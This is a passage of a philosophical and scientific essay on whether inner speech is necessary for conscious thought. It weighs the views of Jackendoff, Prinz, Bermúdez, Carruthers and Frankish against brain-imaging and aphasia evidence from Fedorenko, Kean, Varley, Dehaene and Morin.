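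According to Jackendoff, people benefit from hearing themselves think because the sound gives attention a "handle". Suppose a manager wonders why an employee keeps arriving late. She can picture him walking in at ten and a train stuck outside the station, but the pictures look the same whether or not the train made him late. The word "because" lets her focus on the possible connection and ask whether the train really is the reason. Jackendoff says that once a thought has a handle, people can recall it on purpose, compare it with other thoughts or treat it as a mere supposition. He believes that the number system, the rules of games, organised religion and philosophy all depend on conscious support from language.

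On this view, inner speech helps people think, and some thoughts require it, but it is not the thought itself. The handle doesn't have to be heard, since sign languages also build their signs from small meaningless units, as spoken languages build words from sounds. It is less clear why the handle has to belong to a language. An arrow drawn between two names can also stand for "because", and a person might imagine the arrow. Jackendoff could reply that people learn to use such arrows by talking about them, but that would make language necessary for learning the symbol, not for every later use of it.

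### Consciousness at the middle level

Jackendoff's claim about sound comes from a general theory of perception. When a woman looks at a mug, her visual system first registers disconnected bits of edge and shading. It then represents the mug as seen from her chair, with the handle on the left. Finally, it classifies the object as a mug, whichever way it faces. On this theory, she is conscious of the middle stage. The bits of edge and shading are too disconnected to be what she sees, and the category "mug" leaves out the angle. In language, Jackendoff thinks, the sounds of words are the middle stage and the meaning is the final one.

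The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts most of this and argues that all consciousness is perceptual, so a person can become conscious of a thought only through something sense-like, such as an inner sentence or a mental picture. Martinez Manrique and Vicente, in *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought* (2010), describe how Prinz revised the theory. Jackendoff held that people can attend only to what is already conscious, whereas Prinz thinks people must attend to something before it can become conscious. His evidence is neglect, a condition in which people with brain damage fail to notice things on one side. He takes it to be a disorder of attention. He also suggests that consciousness belongs to the middle stage because that stage is the most useful for guiding action. To pick up the mug, for example, the woman needs to know where the handle is from where she sits.

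Prinz's version depends less on language than Jackendoff's. He suggests, for instance, that someone could think of democracy by picturing people queuing to vote. Words matter most for concepts that are hardest to picture, such as "electron" or "or". If Prinz is right, inner speech is one of several ways to make a thought conscious, although often the most convenient.

Martinez Manrique and Vicente doubt that Prinz's account of attention suits inner speech. A mug is on the table before anyone attends to it, but inner sentences don't seem to be running all the time. It would also be wasteful for the brain to produce them constantly if most went unheard. They think that producing an inner sentence is already a way of directing attention to a thought. This is a good reason to revise what Prinz says about attention, but his claim that consciousness is always sense-like could still be true.

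### Thinking about thoughts

José Luis Bermúdez, another philosopher, accepts that creatures without language can think, but he denies that they can consciously think about their own thoughts. He thinks this requires language, and that pictures can't take its place.

Suppose a woman notices that her neighbour's curtains are closed and concludes that he is away. Then she wonders whether this follows, since he might be ill in bed. She is now thinking about whether one of her thoughts supports another. Bermúdez argues that to do this, she needs both thoughts in a form that she can introspect and that states something, so that one thought can follow from another or contradict it.

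A mental picture of the curtains meets only the second condition. She can introspect it, but it doesn't single out the thought that the curtains are closed from the thought that they are blue or need a wash. A sentence in Fodor's language of thought would meet only the first condition, because nobody can introspect it. Bermúdez concludes that only sentences of a natural language meet both. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him as saying that "we think about thoughts through thinking about the sentences" that might express them.

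Bermúdez concludes from this that without language nobody could reason properly, revise a belief by reflecting on it, or attribute beliefs to other people. Martinez Manrique and Vicente reply that people may attribute beliefs automatically, without consciously considering any thought. For example, when a man sees his daughter looking for her shoes in the wrong cupboard, he seems to know at once where she thinks they are. Bermúdez's argument is more convincing when applied to the deliberate checking of reasons, which is an important part of conscious deliberation but not all of it.

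Much of inner speech consists of fragments, which are a problem for this view because "the curtains!" states no more than a picture of the curtains does. Full sentences can also leave out part of what is meant. "John's car is fast" could be about the car John owns, the one he is driving or the one he has bet on, and the thinker has to add the rest from what she already knows. But if a fragment that needs interpreting can bring a whole thought to mind, so could a picture. Martinez Manrique and Vicente compare this to a person chairing a meeting, who can tell a speaker that time has run out by saying "no time" or by pointing at a watch.

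Bermúdez can still say that nobody has a good mental picture for "unless", and that people tend to put a difficult argument into words when they check it. This would show that language is the best tool for checking arguments, and perhaps the only practical one when the argument is complicated, but not that every conscious thought about a thought needs a sentence.

### Carruthers's changes of mind

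Peter Carruthers first argued that people think in the sentences they hear in their heads, but he later denied that thoughts are ever conscious.

In *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996), Carruthers took introspection at face value. The chapter *The involvement of language in conscious thinking* proposes that people mostly think consciously by imagining sentences. A man who imagines the sentence "The world is getting warmer" thereby thinks that it is, and can then think, "That thought may have been too hasty." Not every imagined sentence is a thought. Someone can repeat a French sentence she doesn't understand, or imagine a squeaky voice announcing that grass is purple, without believing what the sentence says. An imagined sentence is a judgement only if it does what judgements do, such as answer a question or leave a lasting belief. Carruthers admitted that he didn't know what gives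 some imagined sentences this role.

Carruthers also suggested how people might have come to think in this way. Speech may have guided action directly from the beginning. If one hunter said, "We should attack from both flanks," the others could consider that sentence itself without translating it into an inner code. To think consciously in private, people would then only have needed to imagine such sentences and be able to reflect on them. Like Dennett, Carruthers noticed that silence lets people keep their plans to themselves. But he traced conscious thinking mainly to an inborn capacity for language rather than to habits that children pick up from their culture, and he thought that silent thinking had great survival value.

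Two years later, in *Conscious thinking*, Carruthers argued that anyone who rejects his view must accept that decisions that seem conscious are not. Suppose a man says silently, "I'll walk to work." If the sentence merely expresses a decision that his brain has made elsewhere, he learns of the decision by interpreting his own words, much as his wife would if he spoke aloud. Carruthers held that a thought is conscious only if the thinker knows about it without interpretation, so the decision would be unconscious. If the man didn't put the decision into words, Carruthers argued, he would still have to interpret himself to know about it.

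So either the inner sentence is part of the thought, or people have no conscious thoughts of this kind. Carruthers restricted the argument to thoughts that state something, such as "I need more fuel". He accepted that someone trying to fit awkward boxes into a car boot can think consciously in pictures. He found it "somewhat more reasonable" to believe that people have conscious thoughts than to deny it, but he left the choice to readers.

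By 2002 he had come to think that the mind contains many modules, each dealing with one subject, such as the movement of objects or other people's beliefs. He proposed that language alone can join the outputs of different modules, and he considered this a more fundamental job for it. He was worried that inner speech might otherwise contribute too little. If unconscious thinking can already reach every conclusion that people reach in words, perhaps the words only make them aware of those conclusions.

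One module might register the shape of a room, for example, but not its colours. Grammar lets a speaker combine the two kinds of information by adding an adjective to "the long wall" to get "the long blue wall". Carruthers proposed that all thinking of this mixed kind, apart from simple decisions about what to do, takes place in sentences, an idea psychologists have tested on people who had lost their bearings in a room. He thought many of these sentences would have grammar but no sound, and would usually be unconscious. Inner speech would consist of the sentences that also acquire a sound. This proposal made language more important for thought but weakened its link to consciousness, since a sentence could combine information without the person hearing any words in their head. It also raised a new problem, because, as Martinez Manrique and Vicente point out, no module can use the whole sentence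 if each module can process only its own kind of information.

Carruthers later gave up the idea that the sentences are themselves thoughts. Martinez Manrique and Vicente believe he did so because sentences leave too much unsaid. *Thought, language, and the argument from explicitness* presents the problem as being that whatever carries a thought has to be explicit, and natural languages are not. Carruthers also came to stress that introspection, which he had relied on in 1996, can't reveal what form a thought takes in the brain. People hear English words in their heads, but the meaning attached to them could be in an inner code like Fodor's. By 2006 he was describing inner speech as a kind of rehearsal in which the brain prepares to say something, stops before the mouth moves, and makes the imagined sound available to many of its systems at once.

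He therefore took the other option in his 1998 argument. In *Introspection* (2009), he argued that people can introspect what they see, imagine and feel, but not their judgements and decisions. In an interview with Ayan, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he said that people learn of their own decisions by interpreting evidence, including their inner speech. They do this so quickly that they seem to know the decision directly, which he calls "the illusion of immediacy". He wrote on the Oxford University Press blog that beliefs, goals and decisions "pull the strings in the background".

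Carruthers gave Ayan two kinds of reasons for thinking that judgements and decisions are not conscious. The first came from theories of consciousness. According to one theory, a mental state is conscious if it is in working memory, where many parts of the mind can use it. According to another, it is conscious if the person is aware of it without having to interpret herself. He thinks judgements and decisions meet neither condition, because only sense-based material, such as words and pictures, gets into working memory. The second kind came from experiments. People readily invent false explanations without realising it, and autism, he says, limits people's understanding of themselves as well as of others. He infers that people use a single system to understand themselves and others, and that it works by interpretation in both cases.

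This evidence doesn't fully support Carruthers's conclusions. A man who invents a reason for buying a green shirt has misinterpreted himself, but he may still know directly that he decided to buy it. Autism could also affect two abilities even if they are separate. Carruthers has a good case that people know their own minds less well than they suppose. His stronger conclusion, that no decision is ever conscious, depends heavily on what he thinks a conscious decision must be.

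### Deciding about a party

Setting out Frankish's party example step by step separates what the woman says to herself from what happens automatically:

| What she says silently | What happens without words |
|---|---|
| "What will it be like?" | She remembers earlier parties with these colleagues, and the memories lead her to expect Henry |
| "Henry will probably be there." | She gets a sense of how much effort it would take to put up with him |
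| "I can't face that; I won't go." | She treats the matter as settled |

She doesn't choose which parties to remember or calculate how much effort Henry would take, but her sentences determine what her memory and feelings respond to next. If she had asked, "Who will be hurt if I don't go?", she might have remembered a friend who was leaving the company and decided to go.

The last sentence in the table has another role. Frankish thinks that some inner utterances are commitments, which he regards as a distinct kind of mental attitude. Someone who says to herself, "I will go to the gym today," not only reports a decision but also places herself under an obligation, as if she had promised to meet a friend there. She then plans as if the visit were settled, so she packs her trainers and turns down a drink at six. Frankish bases this on the idea that inner speech is conversation turned inward,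 since people commit themselves by what they say in conversation. The same applies to beliefs. Someone who accepts the sentence "The world is getting warmer" adopts a policy of relying on it in later reasoning.

Carruthers, in *The illusion of conscious will* (2007), saw theories like Frankish's as the obvious gap in the case against conscious decisions. He tried to close it by arguing that a real decision leads to action without further reasoning about whether to act on it. A woman who tells herself "I will go to the gym" goes only if she also wants to do what she has told herself she will do, and this desire works unconsciously. So the sentence is at most one cause of her decision.

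In *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, Shepherd replies that Carruthers has not established that people never consciously decide. Promises to others support this doubt. Like an inner commitment, a promise to help a friend move house works only on someone who wants to keep her word, but it still changes what she does on Saturday. Frankish can therefore say that inner commitments are real and effective, even if Carruthers reserves the word "decision" for something else.

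### Carrying the six

Munroe argues that a calculation can depend on an inner word. Suppose a woman multiplies 28 by 8 in her head. Eight eights are sixty-four, so she keeps the four and carries the six. She silently repeats "six" while she works out that two eights are sixteen. Then she adds the six to get twenty-two and arrives at 224.

If her working memory has kept only the sound of "six", which she then has to interpret as a number, she would have had nothing to add without the word. Munroe thinks the same is true of much other reasoning in which people need an intermediate result later.

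In 2023 Munroe went further and argued that some inner utterances function as judgements. He relies on what psychologists call a feeling of rightness. When the woman says "224" to herself, she stops calculating and writes it down if it feels right, but checks the sum if it feels wrong. In his view, the feeling of rightness is a signal that lets a monitoring system in her mind treat the utterance as a judgement. The proposal offers an answer to the question, which Carruthers left open in 1996, of what makes one imagined sentence a judgement and another a fantasy.

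The arithmetic example supports a somewhat weaker claim than dependence on language. The linguist David Lobina, Jackendoff's opponent in the 2020 exchange, points out that working memory also stores visual and spatial information. The woman could picture a small 6 above the tens column, as she would write it on paper. She would have to interpret this figure too, so Munroe's argument still shows that she needs some sense-like symbol to do the sum, though it doesn't have to be a word.

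### Can thinking be conscious if only its sound is?

Jackendoff acknowledged in 2007 that his view seems strange, asking, "How can the contents of consciousness consist of just a string of sounds?" When two passengers on a French train hear the same announcement and only one understands it, their experiences are obviously different even though the sounds are the same.

Jackendoff replies that the brain checks whether a string of sounds is connected to a meaning. If it is, the listener gets a feeling of meaningfulness. Only the passenger who understands French has this feeling. He proposes that similar feelings mark whether a voice comes from outside and whether the person controls it. These would explain how people can tell inner speech from someone else's voice, and why they sometimes can't. He suggests that a person who hears voices is producing inner speech that her brain wrongly marks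 as external.

But a general feeling that a sentence is meaningful isn't enough for someone to know what it means. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke gives the example of someone to whom the words "Meeting tomorrow!" suddenly occur. She might be remembering the meeting or deciding to hold one, or the words might just have popped into her head. Prinz thinks that feelings distinguish these cases, because a judgement comes with a feeling of affirmation and a decision with something more like a command. Martinez Manrique and Vicente answer that she couldn't know from any feeling of this kind which meeting it is. Yet she seems perfectly conscious that it is the budget meeting.

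Carruthers has a better account of this case. He thinks the brain interprets the sound of inner speech and combines the sound with its interpretation, so the sentence already has a meaning when it becomes conscious, as other people's words do when we hear them. On his later view, the act of judging or deciding remains unconscious.

The dispute is partly about what "conscious" means. The woman can say at once which meeting she has in mind, and she can set her alarm for it. The meaning is therefore access conscious in Block's sense, even if Jackendoff is right that inner speech feels like sound with a few feelings attached. Besides these felt qualities, conscious deliberation requires a person to know what she is considering, and she usually does.

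### Does inner speech only report decisions?

Lobina thinks that we usually finish a thought before we put it into words. When someone shouts "Watch out!" at a pedestrian stepping out between two moving cars, she has already noticed, without words, that the gap is too small, and her shout doesn't mention the gap. The party sentences could be similar. Perhaps the woman felt reluctant as soon as she read the invitation, and "I can't face that" only expressed that reluctance. Lobina suspects that philosophers over-intellectualise inner speech because they spend so much time putting their thoughts into words.

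Lobina also draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's point that a situation can prompt people to speak but never compels them to say anything in particular. He therefore doubts that inner questions could drive a chain of reasoning. But Frankish's view doesn't need inner questions to compel particular answers, since a friend's question can change someone's mind without doing so.

The traffic example also differs from the party example. The driver can decide at a glance from the car's speed and the size of the gap, but the woman couldn't answer the question raised by the invitation that way. "What will it be like?" can't be a report of her decision, because it is a question, and in the example she thinks of Henry only after asking it. Her last sentence is easier to explain as a report, since the thought of an evening with Henry may already have put her off by then. Frankish can reply that the sentence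 also commits her, so that she stops going back and forth. Bermúdez suggests that a thought can also become more precise while a person puts it into words. A man who begins, "The trouble with this plan is...", may not know exactly what the trouble is until he has finished the sentence.

Carruthers accepts that inner speech only provides evidence of decisions, but he doesn't think this makes it useless. He told Ayan that conscious reflection affects behaviour because it interacts with unconscious processes. "Henry will probably be there" may express a prediction that the woman's brain has already made, but hearing it may still lead her to consider the downsides of the evening.

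That is enough to support the aid claim, and Frankish's claim that her sentences played a part in this decision. The vehicle claim requires that she could not have consciously deliberated without them, and the example doesn't show this. She might have pictured Henry cornering her in the kitchen and felt the same dread. Some people also report unsymbolised thinking, which is having definite thoughts without words or pictures, so perhaps she could simply have realised that he would be there.

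## The view that thought does not need language

The woman with the party invitation can't show whether deliberation needs words, because she is used to deliberating in them. People who have lost their language are a better test. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024), the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko, with Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, draws on studies of such people and on brain scans of healthy adults. They conclude that people think in some other medium and use language mainly to tell each other what they think.

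If language were the medium of arithmetic, for example, the brain's language areas would have to be active whenever someone did a sum, and anyone who lost language would lose arithmetic too. According to Fedorenko and her co-authors, both predictions fail for every kind of thinking researchers have tested so far, including mathematics, logic, planning and working out what other people believe.

They add that good language skills don't guarantee good thinking. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have intellectual disabilities but speak and understand language almost normally. This matters less for the vehicle claim, which says that inner speech is necessary for conscious deliberation, not that it is sufficient.

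Fedorenko and her co-authors also argue that languages look as if they developed for communication. Common words tend to be short, and grammatically linked words tend to be close together. Chomsky has long cited ambiguity as evidence for the opposite view, since a system built for communication should make the speaker's meaning clear. Fedorenko and her co-authors reply that listeners can usually work out the meaning from context, so speakers save effort by reusing short words with different meanings. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person who has them, so ambiguity would serve no purpose in a language made for thinking.

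Dennett could accept all of this. In his account, people spoke to each other long before they spoke to themselves, so he would expect language to show signs of its use in conversation. To judge whether people now also think in language, we have to look at the evidence from brain scans and patients.

### Finding the language areas

The language network is a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is also active when people produce sentences. It responds more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more to real words than to invented ones, so it seems to process both grammar and meaning.

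The brain's language areas are not in exactly the same place in everyone, and some neighbouring areas have quite different functions. If researchers averaged many brains, they could attribute a neighbouring area's activity to the language areas. Fedorenko's group therefore locates these areas separately in each person. The volunteer lies in a scanner and reads sentences, then strings of invented words such as "blunker". Both involve looking at letters and perhaps sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that volunteer's language areas. The researchers then give the volunteer a different task, such as a sum, and measure the response in the same places.

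The language network is separate from the nearby brain areas that plan mouth movements and recognise speech sounds, neither of which is sensitive to what words mean. Low activity in the language network is therefore good evidence that someone isn't composing or interpreting sentences, but weaker evidence that she has no speech sounds in her head. On Munroe's account, the woman who carries the six keeps only the sound of the word in mind while she does the next step, and she might do that without much help from the language network.

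### Logic in the scanner

Logic is a hard case for Fedorenko's view because, like grammar, it combines small elements by rules, and most people learn it through words such as "if" and "not". Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned 29 adults in the Boston area to test whether logical reasoning uses the language areas, though not everyone did every task.

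In the rule-finding task, 17 volunteers each saw one list of numbers turn into another. For example, 5, 7 became 7, 5, 7, and 6, 8 became 8, 6, 8. They then had to say what 8, 4, 2 would become. One rule that fits both examples is to copy the last number to the front, which would give 2, 8, 4, 2. After eight problems, the researchers showed them the rule in a diagram and asked them to apply it to two more lists. Applying a known rule involves most of the same reading and typing as finding one, so the difference between the two periods should reflect the process of finding the rule.

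In the syllogism task, 23 people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. An easy problem might be: if the coat is long, it isn't red; the coat is long; so it isn't red. A hard one has the same first premise but continues: the coat is red; so it isn't long. Half the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag". In the matrix task, 17 people looked at four geometric patterns and picked the one that didn't fit. In the easy version they could see the odd one out at a glance, and in the hard version they had to work out what the other three had in common.

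The table shows how much more the language areas responded to the first condition in each pair than to the second, as a percentage change in the scanner signal.

| Comparison | Extra response | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences against invented words | 1.55 | Yes |
| Finding a rule against applying it | 0.26 | Yes |
| Hard syllogisms against easy ones | −0.04 | No |
| Hard patterns against easy ones | 0.15 | No |

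The rule-finding effect is real but only about a sixth as large as the effect of reading sentences. While people were looking for a rule, their language areas responded no more than when they read invented words. Perhaps some volunteers occasionally said "backwards" to themselves when they had an idea. That would fit the aid claim, but the response was much weaker than one would expect if they had worked out the rule in sentences.

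The syllogism results need more caution. The language areas responded strongly to both the easy and the hard problems because the volunteers were reading sentences. They didn't respond more when the logic was harder, even though people took longer and made more mistakes. Kean and colleagues infer that the language areas take in the problem and some other part of the brain solves it. This is the most natural reading, but comparing easy and hard problems cancels out whatever they have in common. If people drew every conclusion partly in words, and the hard problems only needed extra checking of another kind, the language areas would show the same pattern.

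The extra work did activate other parts of the brain. Finding rules and solving matrices engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that are active in many difficult tasks. The syllogisms engaged a different group of frontal and parietal areas, so even logic doesn't seem to depend on a single system.

This kind of scan is also slow, and Kean and colleagues accept that it could miss a brief use of words that recordings from inside the skull might catch. An area can also be active in a task without being needed for it, so only people who have lost their language can show what thinking is possible without it. Fedorenko and her co-authors cite a study in which healthy people's language areas responded when they looked at pictures of events, though less than when they read descriptions of the same events. Yet people whose language areas were severely damaged understood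 the pictures as well as healthy people did.

### Two men who had lost their grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often by a stroke. Kean's group tested two men with very severe aphasia, aged 78 and 50 and identified as S.A. and G.S. Both had extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they scored at or near chance on several grammar tests. When they heard "The diver splashed the dolphin", for example, they had great difficulty telling who did the splashing.

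The researchers gave them the rule-finding task on paper. They saw lists of numbers, wrote down their answers and moved on once they had got four in a row right. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. They also took a standard matrix test, choosing the missing piece of a pattern from five options. S.A. solved 25 of the 30 problems, which put him ahead of about 99 per cent of people his age. G.S. solved 26, which put him ahead of about 96 per cent of people his age.

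The matrix scores are more impressive than the results on the rules. Neither man did significantly worse on the rules than a group of 40 people without brain damage, but a statistical test of this kind on a single patient can detect only a large deficit, and S.A. missed almost a quarter of the rules. The men also worked through about four to six rules per session, while the comparison group did ten in one sitting with a short break.

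The researchers couldn't give the men the syllogisms, which are written in words. The matrices require people to guess a rule and eliminate options that break it, so they only partly test deduction. The evidence that pure deduction needs no language therefore comes from brain scans.

There were only two patients, but one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that nobody can reason without grammar. Such patients are rare, and studying people with milder aphasia would be less informative, because they might be reasoning with the language they still have.

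A supporter of the vehicle claim could say that the men had learned to compensate in an unusual way. S.A. has had plenty of time to do so, as he has been taking part in research for more than thirty years. But even then, he would still be reasoning without grammar. Their cases can't establish that everybody else reasons like that. The scans partly fill this gap, since the volunteers in Boston had normal language and apparently made little use of it to find the rules.

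S.A. and G.S. both grew up speaking English, and it may have taught them things they still relied on after they lost it. Kean and colleagues leave open whether people need language to *learn* to reason, though Fedorenko and her co-authors point to deaf children who grew up with little or no language and could still reason in complex ways. Because both men had once acquired a language, their cases don't count against Dennett's subject claim, which requires only that.

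The tests also did not measure awareness. Marbe's professors judged weights correctly without being conscious of judging, and S.A. may have solved some of the matrices in a similar way. This explanation is less convincing for the rules, because the men had to guess, find out whether they were right and try again, which looks a lot like deliberation. G.S. could also draw diagrams of the rules he had found, including one for reversing a list. He evidently had access consciousness of that rule in Block's sense, since he could use it to communicate as well as to answer.

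Still, solving a puzzle on paper is different from deciding whether to go to a party. The puzzle's numbers stay on the page, so the solver doesn't have to repeat them to keep them in mind, or think up the relevant considerations. Everyday observations suggest that aphasia spares some practical deliberation too. *Separating logic and language* (MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, 2026) reports that people with aphasia may still play chess and manage the family's finances. Someone who can decide which bill to pay first is weighing options, but these observations don't show how severe the person's aphasia is or whether she talks to herself while deciding.

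### Sums, causes and other people's beliefs

Rosemary Varley, a neuroscientist at University College London who worked with Kean's group, had been collecting similar cases since at least 2000, and Fedorenko and colleagues rely on them heavily. In one study, people with severe grammatical difficulties did as well as people without brain damage on a range of numerical tasks. In another, a man with severe aphasia could still do algebra. These results are striking because order matters in arithmetic much as it does in grammar. Twelve minus five is different from five minus twelve, just as the diver splashing the dolphin is different from the dolphin splashing the diver. People who can no longer cope with word order can apparently still handle the order of numbers in a calculation.

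The evidence from Varley's patients also supports Lobina's suggestion that the woman who carries the six could have pictured the numeral instead of saying the word. It strongly suggests that the symbol she needs does not have to belong to a sentence.

Varley and Michael Siegal described another patient with severely impaired grammar who could reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. Ian Apperly and colleagues later tested such a patient on beliefs about beliefs. Suppose Anna moves the biscuits from the tin to the cupboard while Ben is out of the room, but Ben sees her through the window. Anna then thinks that Ben thinks the biscuits are still in the tin. Saying this in English requires putting one clause inside another, but Apperly's patient could follow such situations despite his badly damaged grammar.

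This is a problem for Bermúdez's view that nobody could attribute beliefs to other people without language. His critics suggested that people sometimes attribute beliefs automatically, but keeping track of what Anna thinks Ben thinks seems less likely to be automatic. His claim about the deliberate checking of reasons is unaffected, because people can know what someone believes without asking whether the belief is justified.

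Aphasia is also a problem for Carruthers's 2002 proposal that only language can combine information from different parts of the mind. If he were right, people with severe aphasia should be unable to combine it. Fedorenko and her co-authors count these people's preserved reasoning, including their ability to find their way around, as evidence against his proposal.

### Codes without words

If people don't reason in English, they must reason in something else. Fodor proposed a single inner code. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene thinks there are several, each with its own symbols and brain circuits. *Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, 2022) argues that people have separate codes for mathematics, music and geometric shapes, and that these work more like small programming languages than like English.

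Their best evidence comes from a memory game. A dot appears at each of the eight corners of an octagon, one after another, and the player has to reproduce the order. Eight places are more than most people can hold in working memory, and players got irregular sequences wrong more than half the time. They did much better when the path formed a zigzag or a pair of squares, and could often predict the rest after seeing only the first three to five positions. This was true of educated adults, preschool children, and Mundurucu people in the Amazon who had little or no schooling.

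Dehaene's group proposes that players store a short program that generates the eight positions, rather than the positions themselves. The program for a zigzag might be to jump to the mirror-image corner, start again one corner further on, and do this four times. Two squares are a repetition of a repetition, since the player turns through a right angle four times and then does the same from the next corner. The researchers wrote out a complete set of instructions for building these programs and calculated the shortest program for each sequence. Its length predicted how hard people found the sequence to remember, although every sequence had the same eight positions.

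When people followed the dot with their eyes in a scanner, their gaze jumped ahead of it more often on sequences that a short program could describe. Activity in parietal and prefrontal areas on both sides of the brain rose as the programs got longer, then fell when a sequence was too irregular for any short program to describe. These areas are distinct from the classical language areas.

Saying a word like "zigzag" to herself would help a player remember the sequence, but the word doesn't specify which corner comes next, so she also needs some other representation. The experiment therefore supports the distinction between symbolic thought and speech. It is weaker evidence about consciousness, because someone whose eyes jump to the right corner needn't be aware of following a program. A composer working out how a melody should continue would be a better example of conscious deliberation in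 a nonverbal code, if she does it without talking to herself.

Dehaene agrees with Dennett that a special ability sets human minds apart, but he thinks it is the ability to combine symbols, and that spoken language is one of several ways humans use it. In experiments on how people and other primates see shapes, simpler models without symbols were enough to explain the other primates' behaviour. If he is right, evidence that humans think in a distinctive way does not by itself show that language is the cause.

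### When language and reasoning fail together

S.A. and G.S. are not typical of people with aphasia. Gainotti (2021), in *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, reviews decades of studies in which people with aphasia, as a group, did poorly on tasks that don't involve speaking. In some of his own team's work, they had little difficulty picking out pictures of fruit or of red things. They had much more trouble choosing the picture that fit both categories, such as a cherry.

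Juliana Baldo and colleagues found that stroke patients with worse language also did worse on Raven's matrices, a test much like the one S.A. and G.S. took. People with aphasia had particular difficulty with problems that required relating several features to each other rather than matching a pattern by eye. The difficulty was associated with damage to parts of the left temporal lobe that are essential for language. Baldo suggested that healthy people solve the harder problems partly by talking to themselves.

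Gary Lupyan and Daniel Mirman found something similar with everyday objects. People with aphasia could group things that have a lot in common, such as farm animals, but they struggled to group things that share only one feature, such as being green. Those who were worse at naming objects also did worse at this. Perhaps a word like "green" helps people attend to the colour and ignore everything else.

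Kean's group explains correlations like these by the location of the damage. A stroke damages whatever tissue depends on the blocked artery, and the language areas lie close to areas used for other kinds of thinking. A large stroke is likely to damage both, so language and reasoning would tend to fail together even if neither depended on the other. The cases of S.A. and G.S. support this explanation, because both men had hardly any grammar but did better than most people on a matrix test. If losing language were enough to cause the failures that Baldo observed, they should have failed too.

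This is a strong argument against the claim that solving matrices *requires* language, but a weaker one against the claim that words help. The two men who did well without grammar might have done even better with it, or might always have been unusually good at such puzzles. Gainotti notes that language loss went with poor scores on abstract matrices as well as on tasks about familiar objects. He thinks part of the trouble may come from a damaged store of concepts and part from being unable to use silent language to work through a problem. Fedorenko and her co-authors answer Lupyan with a scanning study in which sorting objects into categories did not engage the language network, but they accept that words and other symbols can make some tasks easier.

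### Do people with aphasia still talk to themselves?

These results threaten the vehicle claim only if the patients had no inner speech they could have used to do the tasks. Tests of speaking and understanding don't settle this. Many people with aphasia say they can hear a word in their head but can't say it aloud. And since much inner speech consists of fragments, a man who can't tell who splashed whom might still say "backwards" to himself while looking at a list of numbers.

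Alexander, Hedrick and Stark (2024), in *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, asked 23 people with long-standing aphasia about their inner speech. A researcher first went through examples with each participant until they could tell inner speech from other experiences, such as picturing an object without having the word for it. Then, twice a day on weekdays for three weeks, participants received a text message asking whether they had been talking to themselves silently at that moment. On average they answered yes 78 per cent of the time, with individual rates ranging from under 25 per cent to 100 per cent. Among the most common uses they reported were remembering, planning and motivating themselves.

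This is far above the average of 26 per cent in the study of healthy students, but the two figures aren't comparable. The students had long interviews about each moment, which tend to make people more careful about what they count as inner speech. The people with aphasia also knew roughly when to expect a message and what it would ask, which may have prompted them to talk to themselves. Still, the study shows that we can't infer much from a diagnosis of aphasia about whether someone has inner speech. Alexander and colleagues found no link between the severity of the aphasia and the amount of inner speech.

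However, none of the 23 had severe aphasia. About half had a mild form, and almost a third had scores in the range for latent aphasia or no aphasia. The researchers needed people who could understand the questions, so they generally required a minimum score on a test of sentence comprehension. The same difficulty would arise with S.A. and G.S., because the people whose inner speech matters most to the argument are the least able to answer questions about it.

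Inner speech can also disappear while language survives. In *Inner Speech and Consciousness* (2009), the psychologist Alain Morin describes a mute patient with no inner speech who could still understand speech, read, write, remember and calculate. Words called up vivid pictures in his mind, which he used in place of inner speech. If he really had no inner speech and could also consciously weigh a decision, his case counts against the vehicle claim more directly than those of S.A. and G.S. Morin calls it the only such case in the scientific literature.

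### Jill Bolte Taylor's silence

Morin argues that without inner speech, self-consciousness, which he usually calls self-awareness, stays "primitive, vague, and unelaborated". A woman who is bored may become aware of her boredom by saying to herself, "I'm bored," and once she has named it she can ask what to do about it. Morin doesn't think that consciousness in general depends on inner speech. He writes that people with aphasia "always remain fully alert and conscious".

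Part of Morin's evidence comes from brain scans. *Self-awareness and the left inferior frontal gyrus* (Morin and Michaud, 2007) reviewed 59 studies of people who were thinking about themselves, for example about their emotions or personality. Almost 60 per cent of the studies found activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region that people use in inner speech. But the region also helps people choose between competing answers and interpret other people's hand movements, as Morin acknowledges, so activity there doesn't show that people were talking to themselves. Morin has also conceded, on the website Understanding Consciousness & The Brain, that self-awareness may be possible without language.

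His most vivid evidence is the story of Jill Bolte Taylor, a Harvard neuroanatomist who had a stroke in the left half of her brain on the morning of 10 December 1996, when she was 37 (Kross, 2021, *What A Neuroanatomist Gained From Briefly Losing Her Inner Voice*). For a time she lost nearly all her inner speech. In her book *My Stroke of Insight* (2006), she describes "the dramatic silence that had taken residency inside my head". She thought the silence had changed her sense of who she was.

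In *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech* (2009), Morin concludes from Jill Bolte Taylor's book about her stroke that her self-awareness was impaired overall. Morin also lists specific losses in her awareness of her body, her sense of being a separate individual, her memories of her own life, and emotions that involve a view of oneself, such as embarrassment.

A stroke large enough to stop a person's inner speech is likely to cause other damage as well. Losing track of where one's body ends, for instance, doesn't seem to result from losing inner speech, since most people can feel where their feet are without using words. The memory loss may also have had a separate cause. Kean's group raises this objection against those who link language loss with poor reasoning, and it applies at least as strongly here, with only one patient and no testing.

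A published reply, *Self-awareness without inner speech* (2009), disputes Morin's reading of the book, arguing that Taylor's losses were piecemeal rather than global, that her account is sometimes confusing, and that she describes being aware of herself when she had no inner speech. The last point is especially damaging to Morin. Taylor was struck by the silence in her head, so she must have noticed something about her own mind, and she can't have done so by telling herself about it in words.

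She may have noticed it only later, when her language had come back. She published the book ten years after the stroke, and by then she had told the story in words and could have added a point of view that she didn't have at the time. But if this makes her memory of those weeks too unreliable, her account can't show either that she was aware of herself or that she wasn't.

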